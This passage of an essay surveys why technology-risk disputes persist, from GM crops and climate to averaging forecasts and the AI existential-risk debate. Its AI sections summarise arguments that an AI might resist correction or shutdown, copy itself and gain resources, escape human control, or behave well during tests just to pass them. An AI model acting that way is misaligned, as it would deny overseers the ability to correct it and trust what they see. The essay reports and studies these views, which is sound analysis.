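Other writers think that many of these disputes are only partly about danger. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that technical work does not resolve political controversies, even those with a technical side. The paper's first example is the American presidential election of 2000, which ended when the Supreme Court stopped a recount in Florida, although the two sides had not agreed on a count. Sarewitz argues that in environmental disputes, science gives each side its own respectable facts, so more research gives both sides more to argue with.

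The dispute over genetically modified crops shows how this could happen. According to a philosopher writing in Issues in Science and Technology, experts who favour the crops cite surveys of farmers, which describe real conditions but often have weak methods. Experts who oppose them cite controlled experiments, which are rigorous but may say little about ordinary farms. Both kinds of evidence are legitimate, and a new study of either kind will mostly persuade people who already preferred that kind. The philosopher thinks the underlying disagreement is about whether to treat food mainly as a commodity or as part of a culture and a landscape. If so, better safety tests would not end the dispute.

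Values can also affect which mistakes people try to avoid. In the 2000s the climate sceptics Steven McIntyre and Ross McKitrick attacked a graph showing that recent warming was unusual compared with the past thousand years. McIntyre was concerned about accepting a wrong estimate, while the climate scientists Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann, who defended the graph, wanted to balance that risk against the risk of rejecting a right one. A philosopher suggests that the choice depends partly on whether one thinks needless climate policy would be worse than unchecked warming, a question that temperature records cannot settle.

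Sarewitz's stronger claim, that research makes controversies worse, is harder to support. Inkstain's *Cadiz, scientization, and how Dan Sarewitz almost drove me out of journalism* (2015) describes a small test of its author's prediction. Three years earlier, the author, a journalist, had predicted that science would not settle a dispute over the Cadiz project, a plan to pump water from beneath the Californian desert. After more studies, the two sides still disagreed about the harm to the desert and the amount of water. This shows that research failed to end one dispute in three years, but it doesn't show that research prolonged the dispute.

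The Slate article *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) reports that after 20 years and $25 billion of American government research, the political fight over global warming was more bitter than ever. It attributes this partly to causes besides the research, including a failed summit in Copenhagen and stubborn partisanship in Congress. Climate scientists had largely agreed by the early 1990s that people were warming the planet, so research narrowed the disagreement among specialists while politicians moved apart.

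The record on GM crops supports a weaker version of the argument. Twenty years of studies brought most specialists close to agreement that the crops on sale were safe to eat, but the public dispute continued. Some of the objections were to patents, industrial farming and the threat to the cultural meaning of maize in Mexico, which toxicity studies could not have addressed. There is little sign that the studies prolonged the dispute, however, and the recombinant DNA case shows that research can settle the question of danger even when a dispute also involves values.

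### Money and party loyalty

Companies can profit from keeping a dispute open, because doubt is often enough to delay regulation. Tobacco firms paid for research for this purpose. Less deliberate bias may be more common. Peter Sandman advised organisations on risk controversies for four decades. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), he writes that when he asked his clients' experts for their opponents' best arguments, they thought the question unfair surprisingly often, even in a confidential meeting. He also observed that experts who see large benefits in a policy usually think its drawbacks are small, although a policy can have both large benefits and large drawbacks.

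Money alone doesn't seem to keep disputes alive. Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons had a great deal to lose, yet governments agreed to limit the gases only thirteen years after the first warning. Commercial pressure seems to work best while the evidence is still ambiguous.

Public opinion does not simply follow campaigners' positions either. Mandel found that 6 of 13 American groups active on nuclear power took a wholly one-sided position, a much smaller share than among groups active on GM products. But surveys showed that individuals were more divided over nuclear power than over GM products, the opposite of what we would expect if campaigners set the pattern of public opinion.

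Party loyalty can divide people without making them irrational. People give more weight to statements from experts they trust, so two people who trust different parties' experts can draw different conclusions from the same debate. The political scientist John Bullock argues that disagreement between partisans is therefore never clear evidence of bias, and he finds that their reactions to new information are surprisingly close to what Bayes' rule would require.

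Climate change is the obvious example of party loyalty keeping people apart, because American parties have taken opposing positions on it. In the 2015 Pew surveys, 87 percent of scientists but 50 percent of the public thought climate change was mostly due to human activity. But party loyalty does not explain why the public differs from scientists on other subjects. The surveys also found that 68 percent of scientists and 28 percent of the public thought it safe to eat food grown with pesticides, and that 65 percent of scientists and 45 percent of the public wanted more nuclear power plants. Sandman notes that scientists are arguably to the right of the public on these subjects.

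After reading about nanotechnology in Kahan's experiment, liberals and conservatives divided significantly, but Republicans and Democrats did not. Neither party had made nanotechnology an issue, so their members had no party position to adopt. Party loyalty probably does more to keep a dispute going once politicians have taken sides than to start one.

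## Is a middle view more likely to be right?

Outsiders who cannot judge the evidence in a long dispute often assume that the truth lies about halfway between the camps. Logicians call this reasoning the argument to moderation and count it as a fallacy. Palomar College's *False Compromise* quotes the essayist William Hazlitt, who in 1816 ridiculed a critic for thinking that "truth lies in the middle, between the extremes of right and wrong." Still, averaging several people's estimates often improves accuracy, so a middle view may sometimes be a reasonable guess.

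### Do the two sides' errors cancel out?

The argument for a middle view is that each camp has seen part of the truth and exaggerates in its own direction, so the exaggerations cancel out and the truth lies between the camps.

Each side in a dispute has often seen something the other missed. Opponents of GM crops had good reason to worry about weeds that resist glyphosate, and supporters could point to a fall in insecticide use. But being right about weeds doesn't make the opponents half right about whether GM soya is safe to eat. If a question has a yes-or-no answer, one side is wrong about it, though an estimate of 25% may be a reasonable way to express uncertainty about the answer.

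For questions of degree, errors cancel only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose two toxicologists estimate how many people a pesticide harms each year. One says 1,000 and the other 3,500, so their average is 2,250. If the true number is 2,000, they are wrong by 1,000 and 1,500, but the average is wrong by only 250. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this bracketing and show that the average must then beat the typical judge on the usual measures of error. If the true number is 5,000, the toxicologists are wrong by 4,000 and 1,500, and the average is wrong by 2,750. That is no better than the typical judge and much worse than the toxicologist who said 3,500.

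Yaniv (2012) divides an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging shrinks the random errors, but it cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. If two toxicologists rely on studies that ended too early to detect slow poisoning, both will underestimate the harm. Something like this may have happened with leaded petrol, where even some early critics seem to have underestimated the harm.

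Politicians use a cruder version of the argument. The dictionary of argumentation from the French research laboratory ICAR gives the example of a speaker who says that attacks from both the far left and the far right prove that a policy is good. A bad policy could attract the same attacks.

### Moving the middle

Either side can move the middle by taking a more extreme position. In an example from Logically Fallacious' *Argument to Moderation*, a seller asks a fair $20,000 for a car. The buyer says it is worth $1 and proposes a compromise of $10,000. If the buyer had offered $16,000, splitting the difference would have produced a price of $18,000, so the absurd offer would save the buyer $8,000.

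The same trick works on estimates of danger. Suppose nearly all specialists put the chance of harm from a product at 30%, and its manufacturer pays a few people to say it is zero. If a journalist gives the two positions equal space and a reader averages them, the reader will arrive at 15%, although nobody has learned anything new about the product.

Reporting can create opposing positions without anyone intending to deceive. Stix and Maas cite research on the dispute between Drexler and Smalley arguing that popular science media turned a vague set of uncertainties about nanotechnology into two irreconcilable views, although both men were enthusiastic about the field.

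### Should equally competent people split the difference?

Philosophers have debated an idealized version of the problem, in which two people have the same evidence and each regards the other as an epistemic peer, meaning someone equally likely to judge the matter correctly. They then reach opposite conclusions. According to the equal weight view, each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own.

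Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view with the example of two friends who watch a close horse race and see different horses win. Suppose it were reasonable for the first friend to be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times, and could conclude that the other was the worse judge without checking a single result. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that each friend should be only 50% sure.

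The equal weight view does not always recommend an average. Elga discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends work out what each owes for a modest dinner. One gets $28 and the other $280, but neither should settle on the average of $154. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have expected to be right in any disagreement where the other's answer looked absurd, and Elga says the friend should follow that earlier expectation.

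Elga also thinks that people on opposite sides of a tangled controversy are rarely peers in the required sense. In one of his examples, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and what rights they have. Ann believes that Beth is wrong on those related questions, so she has no reason to think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion. Two people arguing about GM crops may similarly disagree about company-funded studies, patents and how much proof safety requires. Under the equal weight view, people in the most entrenched disputes therefore need to adjust their opinions least. Elga thinks that two people who share most of their outlook and differ on only a few linked issues should give each other's views significant weight, which is more than people usually do. But he considers such cases a small share of the disagreements over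 controversial matters.

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not move halfway toward someone who disagrees. Suppose the shared evidence makes a claim 20% likely, and one person believes this while the other misjudges the evidence and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the evidence no longer affects what they believe, because only their earlier opinions count. Kelly's second example is worse for the equal weight view, which holds that both people should move halfway. The evidence supports 30%, but the two people carelessly say 70% and 90%. If they then agree on 80%, the view counts them as reasonable because each has given the other's opinion equal weight.

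The halfway point also depends on who happens to be in the conversation. In Kelly's example, an atheist who gives God's existence a 10% chance and an agnostic who gives it 50% would both move to 30%. If the atheist had met an equally confident believer instead, both would have become agnostics.

Kelly's position, the total evidence view, is that people should weigh other people's opinions together with the original evidence. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should usually become a little less confident if a careful colleague rejects it, because the colleague's opinion is evidence too. This view is sound but hard to apply, since each side in a dispute normally believes the other misread the evidence. Kelly also grants that someone who knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80% can reasonably say 50%. The midpoint is therefore a reasonable starting estimate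 for an outsider, but less so for someone who can examine the evidence.

### What research on forecasting shows

Averages do well in tests where researchers can check the answers. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built an AI system that makes ten separate forecasts of the same event. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Single forecasts scored 0.1182, and the average of ten scored 0.1140.

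Alur and colleagues also asked another AI model to reconcile the ten forecasts. When it only read them and weighed their arguments, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average. When it first searched for the facts on which the forecasts disagreed, it scored 0.1125. The differences are small, but they suggest that investigating a disagreement can work better than averaging the forecasts.

The largest improvement came from moving the average away from 50%. Alur and colleagues used a formula that turns 70% into about 81% and 30% into about 19%, which lowered the score to 0.1076. They think this helps because AI models hedge too much. The same step, known as extremizing, has also improved human forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock and a co-author, who describe changing 70% to perhaps 85% as part of the method that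 won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency.

Extremizing can help people who don't hedge, because different people may know different things. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example. Two experts both start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and drop to 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together the evidence divides them by nine, which gives 10% rather than the average of 25%. If they had instead started at 10% and each risen to 25%, the average would still be 25%, but the right combined estimate would be 50%.

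So it is useful to move the average away from the base rate, which may not be 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) propose a correction of this kind for averages of numerical forecasts. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain that each expert's forecast already includes the base rate, so the average counts it too many times. They also show that the correction should be smaller when experts share information, and that the average should sometimes move towards the base rate instead.

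This makes the technique difficult to use in technology risk disputes. Specialists often read the same studies, so five worried experts may provide little more evidence than one. There is also no agreed base rate for how often new technologies prove dangerous. Forecasters in these tests can learn from thousands of questions with known answers, but people arguing about self-copying nanomachines had no such questions to learn from.

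*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that, in the worst case, no formula using only experts' final forecasts does better than following one expert picked at random. It then shows that asking the experts further, carefully structured questions can overcome this limit. Someone judging a dispute therefore has good reason to find out what each side knows before averaging their forecasts.

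### The middle of 0.1% and 50%

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and a worrier puts it at 50%. The ordinary average is 25.05%. But people can also take the midpoint on a scale where equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 999 and the worrier's are 1 to 1, so the midpoint is the square root of their product, which is about 1 to 31.6, or 3.1%. Each number is halfway between the two estimates on its own scale, but the first is about eight times the second.

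| Sceptic | Worrier | Ordinary average | Average on the odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 25.05% | 3.1% |
| 0.001% | 50% | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 45.05% | 8.7% |

The table also shows that the ordinary average hardly changes when the sceptic becomes a hundred times more confident, but the odds average falls to a tenth of its former value. Someone who wanted a low figure could therefore exploit the odds average by finding a person willing to name an absurdly small number.

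The choice could determine which policy is better. In the earlier example, a disaster would cost 1,000 units and a ban would cost 100. If the probability of disaster is 25%, the ban prevents an expected loss of 250 units and is worth its cost. If the probability is 3.1%, the ban prevents an expected loss of only 31 units and is not worth its cost.

Each method has a mathematical flaw. The result of ordinary averaging depends on whether people average before or after they update on new evidence. If the sceptic and the worrier learn of the ten safe years described in the previous section, they reach 10.4% by averaging first and then updating by Bayes' rule, but 12.9% by updating first and then averaging. The odds average gives 1.1% in either order. Jehle and Fitelson, in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, find that the most obvious ways of making the equal weight view precise are untenable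 for people who follow Bayes' rule.

Averaging odds, however, can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while averaging the probabilities gives each a third.

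The essay argues that the ordinary average is right when one expert has the correct model and nobody knows which. A commenter objected with the example of a lottery in which nine people say that a ticket has one chance in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The ordinary average then makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replied that the tenth person is sometimes the only one who has looked up the facts. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone. Other commenters reported that averaging odds usually beats ordinary averaging on Metaculus, a site where forecasters answer many questions whose outcomes later become known.

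In a dispute between two rival theories, such as the one over whether anyone could build a self-copying nanomachine, the ordinary average makes more sense, but only if each estimate is weighted by how plausible its theory is. Someone who gives the worrier's theory a 10% chance of being right and the sceptic's 90% should estimate the danger at about 5%. Choosing those weights requires judging the arguments, which splitting the difference seemed to make unnecessary.

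### Compromises in policy

People can have good reason to adopt a middle policy without believing that the risk is moderate. The Asilomar compromise was a sensible precaution, even though most biologists later decided that the danger had been very small, because it delayed research only briefly and nobody in 1975 could rule out something much worse.

Other compromises are worse than either extreme. The Middle Way Society cites the biblical story in which King Solomon proposes to divide a baby between two women who both claim it. Technology policy could produce a similar mistake. Suppose unrestricted research has a 20% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, which makes the expected loss 200. A worldwide ban would remove the risk but lose 100 units of benefits. A voluntary pause that only careful laboratories observed might lose 50 units of benefits and reduce the risk only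 to 19%, because careless laboratories were the more likely source of a disaster. Its total expected loss would be 240 units, more than with a full ban or no restriction.

### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

Stix and Maas propose a way to choose policies without settling which beliefs are right. Some AI researchers worry mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others worry mainly about the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas suggest that the two groups should support the same measures for different reasons. For example, limits on publishing research that criminals could misuse would appeal to people worried about fraud today and to people worried about powerful AI becoming freely available later. They also suggest that the groups cooperate on military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities manipulate citizens. Officials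 would then hear one set of proposals instead of two competing ones.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements are brittle. The parties have never discussed their reasons, so they may not know which new circumstances would divide them, as ten safe years divided the sceptic and the worrier over testing. An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy.

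Agreement may also be only apparent. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names particular safety tests with a principle that developers should act responsibly. Almost anyone can sign the principle, because it doesn't commit them to doing anything.

Their proposal also deals with an easier disagreement than most disputes over technology risk. Both of their groups think AI needs regulation and differ mainly over which harms matter most. An enthusiast who expects a rule to do more harm than good has no reason to support it unless it is made less burdensome or they get something in return.

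## What do the sides in the AI risk dispute disagree about?

People who argue about the dangers of AI disagree mostly about what future systems will do, how quickly those systems will arrive, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. A few of the most important of these questions have no middle answer. People on different sides seldom disagree about whether human extinction would be bad, and they disagree less than one might expect about what current systems can do.

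### Four positions

Some people, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, think a catastrophe is likely unless AI development slows or changes. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. According to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

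Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument that AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, so its goals may differ from theirs. Whatever its goals, it will achieve them more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and stops anyone from changing them. If it can also improve its own design, it may soon become far more capable than people, who would then be unable to correct it. Disaster could also come without superintelligence, if criminals or terrorists use AI to make biological weapons.

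Timing matters a great deal to this camp. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes the scenario *AI 2027* as one in which AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives a wider range in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thinks the result will make calculations about AI's limits irrelevant.

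Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead think AI is a powerful but normal technology, whose effects will arrive as fast as institutions adapt to it. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates inventing an AI method from the later work of building products, persuading people to use them and reorganising workplaces around them. Electricity brought factories few gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs. Uses where mistakes are dangerous tend to spread even more slowly. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

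Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that organisations trust a machine with important decisions only after it has done well on lesser ones, so a system that took orders absurdly literally would fail early. A capable system might behave well during tests just to pass them, but they consider detecting such deception an engineering problem that AI can help with. Those more alarmed about AI think a superintelligence would defeat any test.

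Kapoor and colleagues have since stressed how powerful they expect AI to become, writing in November 2026 that they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

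Other critics think that AI's present harms matter most. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch points to misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term "AI" began as marketing in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered politics or the power of large companies. But their review left out books and online essays, where much of the case for existential risk appears.

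Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no evidence that such talk caused the surge of investment in AI, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Their objection is still fair, because a claim about distraction needs evidence that attention to one problem reduced attention to the other. Critics don't need the claim, though, since present harms could deserve priority because people are already suffering them.

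Finally, some people favor developing AI quickly. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that AI will save the world and that warnings of extinction are untestable. He also calls them self-contradictory, because they describe machines clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. President Trump gave a different reason in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." Someone could accept Trump's reason and still fear the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI has both predicted an "unimaginably great" future and signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

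### Why two camps is the wrong picture

Altman's case is hard to fit into a division between two camps. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to a slightly different division, between researchers worried about present harms and those worried about later dangers, which Stix and Maas hoped to bridge. That division leaves out the enthusiasts.

Bristow and colleagues call the stereotyped groups Ethics and Alignment, and find that they have much in common. Both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same rules. Members of each group also disagree among themselves. People combine their answers in many ways on questions such as whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether open models are dangerous, and whether a race between countries is unavoidable. The groups do not divide neatly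 along party lines, since people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously.

Some people fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues list security specialists, the open source community, people in poorer countries, and two movements called e/acc and d/acc. E/acc wants to accelerate technology in general. D/acc, which grew out of an essay by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, wants to accelerate technologies that help people defend themselves. It shares the alarmed camp's concern about danger and the enthusiasts' liking for speed, so it is not halfway between them on either question.

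Others reject the terms of the debate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the argument to 1990s science fiction and call it a "scandal" that this old dream still shapes discussion. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), Watters rejects even the word "normal".

Bristow and colleagues fear that the stereotypes will become self-fulfilling, as people pushed into one camp stop listening to the other. But they do not measure how closely people's answers to the various questions correlate. If nearly everyone who feared uncontrollable AI also opposed open models and wanted development to slow, two camps would be a crude but useful summary. Bristow and colleagues also say that arguably one of the root differences is how likely people think it is that AI will escape control, and that this feeds disputes over urgency,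 money and regulation. That one question may therefore explain much of how people divide. But if they differ along several lines, there is no single midpoint between them.

### What divides the guests on one podcast

Truong and colleagues studied the Lex Fridman podcast to find where arguments about AI differ. The latest version of their study, from September 2026, covers almost all of the first 493 episodes, which run from 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, which were classed as facts, forecasts, claims about causes, values or definitions. Two models worked separately at each step, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

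Truong and colleagues used models to find 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82 percent of these pairs as conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together. For those pairs, the models also identified the particular claims that clashed, and separated root disagreements from ones that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

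The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are overstated, and Yampolskiy are one such pair. The models found seven disagreements between them, but only three root disagreements. The first is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up. The second is whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones in time, and the third is whether the history of inventing countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance. Settling the first would settle four of the others, including whether AI is more like a jet engine, which became safer as engineers improved it, or a perpetual motion machine.

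| Kind of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |

The table gives the average share in each pair. Causes and forecasts together accounted for about two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk, and values accounted for 11.1 percent. Facts made up nearly 39 percent of the premises in those arguments but only 19 percent of the root disagreements, so the guests mostly accepted each other's facts.

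Arguments about jobs mainly concern the future. Optimists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, as they have before, while some pessimists think the pattern will break once machines can do mental work. Only 37 percent of the opposing pairs on jobs contradicted each other.

The figure was even lower, 26 percent, for the third category, the risk to human relationships. Values made up about a third of the disagreements in this category. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, told Fridman that these companions can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute Kuyda's measurements, but doubted that comfort from a machine is as good as human company. This category had only 65 opposing conclusions, too few to establish that values play a larger part in the disagreements than in the arguments.

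There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The guests are people one host chose to interview, and a programme about science and technology probably attracts arguments about mechanisms. The thousands of pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so one talkative guest can affect many of them. Truong and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error, and causes and forecasts still stood out. The percentages also count all disagreements equally, though a single clash over how much the interests of future generations matter could be more important to a speaker than five over engineering.

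People also leave many of their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5 percent of the value premises and could have missed others. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were later sorted. They had also reviewed an earlier version's output for the same 30 summaries, so unfamiliar summaries would have been a harder test. The arguments people give on a podcast may also differ from the ones that convinced them. An experiment that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts, which makes the general result more believable than the exact shares.

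### Disagreements about how to read history

Fisher and Severini are less hopeful than Truong and colleagues that evidence can narrow disagreements over forecasts, because they think people disagree about what counts as evidence. In the debate over whether advanced AI will transform society at all, they distinguish "transformationalists", who expect it to, from "skeptics". A transformationalist may fear AI or long for it. Fisher and Severini find three differences between the camps that technical knowledge cannot settle.

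One disagreement is over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it. Some philosophers say only living things can be intelligent. This question may matter less to the dispute over danger than to the dispute over what the word "intelligent" means, since a machine that could design a virus would be dangerous whether or not it counted as intelligent.

The sides also disagree about the time frame for judging predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws a curve of rising complexity from the Big Bang to the 2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years because he distrusts longer forecasts. Their views are hard to test against each other because Acemoglu declines to forecast the period that matters most to Kurzweil.

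Third, the sides disagree about the path of technological progress. Transformationalists tend to expect each advance to speed up the next. Skeptics expect progress to slow as bottlenecks accumulate, and can cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fits most trends to S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. In 2005 he wrongly expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent, but it has passed 90 percent in the United States.

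Recent progress may not settle that argument. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at the same value and pace but slows as it nears a limit of 1,000. After four years they stand at 16 and 15.8, a difference that hardly any measurement could detect. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506. Someone who sees four years of rapid improvement can fit either curve to it, and will probably choose the one they already believed in.

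But Fisher and Severini go too far if they mean that evidence has no bearing on the path of progress, because the two curves eventually separate. Researchers can also measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do repeatedly.

### Which disagreements could end in the middle?

Sorting the disagreements by kind shows where a middle view is even possible.

| Question | Kind | Alarmed pole | Opposite pole | Could the answer lie between? |
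|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI escape human control and cause extinction? | Yes or no | Yes, unless development changes | No | No |
| Can people reliably control a superintelligence? | Yes or no | No | Yes | No |
| How soon will AI transform the economy? | Degree | Within a decade | Over several decades | Yes |
| How much does AI speed up AI research? | Degree | Enough for a runaway loop | Very little | Yes |
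| How much harm does AI do now? | Degree | A great deal | Little beside its benefits | Yes |
| How much testing should the law require? | Policy | Extensive tests before release | None | Yes |
| Who should have access to the most powerful models? | Policy | A few supervised developers | Everyone | Yes, but it may work badly |

The economy, for example, might take 20 years to change, which is slower than the AI Futures Project expects and faster than electricity took.

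Much of the dispute may depend on how much AI progress in each field requires slow real-world testing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games such as chess by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, whose makers had to test each improvement on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor say AlphaZero took a few hours and self-driving cars more than two decades. Some fields will probably resemble chess and others driving, so on average the truth may well lie between the camps. That would not reassure the alarmed camp, because its argument depends mainly on one field, AI research. If AI research resembles chess, AI could improve itself rapidly even while hospitals and law firms changed slowly.

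The sides already agree on some policies. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues joined Daniel Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project in backing openness from developers, independent audits and a ban on AI running critical systems by itself. A government could also easily divide its spending between work on biased algorithms and work on uncontrollable AI.

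Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a compromise on access to powerful models is unlikely to work, because each side's remedy worsens the danger the other side fears. Restricting the models to a few developers might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in those companies. Spreading the models widely would limit that power and help defenders find flaws in their own systems, but it might release a superintelligence nobody could control. Licensing 50 companies would be a middle policy, but it might neither contain a superintelligence nor prevent the concentration of power.

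## Have the sides on AI risk moved towards each other?

Many people who doubted that AI would advance quickly have moved towards those who expected it to. Estimates of how dangerous AI is have hardly converged since 2022, when researchers first tested directly whether they would. More people now say that development should slow down, but they disagree about when and how, and the American government opposes the idea.

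### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether argument brings the two sides closer together. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast the risks facing humanity over the next century. Some were experts on those risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about events at most a few years away. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another.

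Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of debate, with the largest disagreement over AI. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months spent partly on other questions was too short to absorb them.

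The second project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, dealt with that objection. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

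| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups' estimates fell by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The worried group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

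The project had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the worried experts. The result therefore shows how hard it is to change the minds of people with settled views, but it is weak evidence about undecided people.

### What each side said would change its mind

The two groups wanted different evidence. The worried experts' most informative questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics wanted to know whether anybody would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. Long theoretical arguments did not persuade the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would.

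One of the best questions for both groups was whether, before 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, and a no would reassure the experts. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and expert only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, averaged over both possible answers.

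They also worked out how far a fairly informative question would move each side. A worried person who puts the risk at 25% would drop to 6.2% if some event happened by 2030 and rise to 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic who puts it at 1% would rise to 3.4% if a different event happened and drop to 0.4% if it did not. Even if both events happened, their estimates would still differ, at 6.2% and 3.4%.

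Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change among trusted peers would suggest that something surprising had come to light. The result could also mean that people change their minds along with their peers, in which case a few prominent converts may persuade more people than a good argument would.

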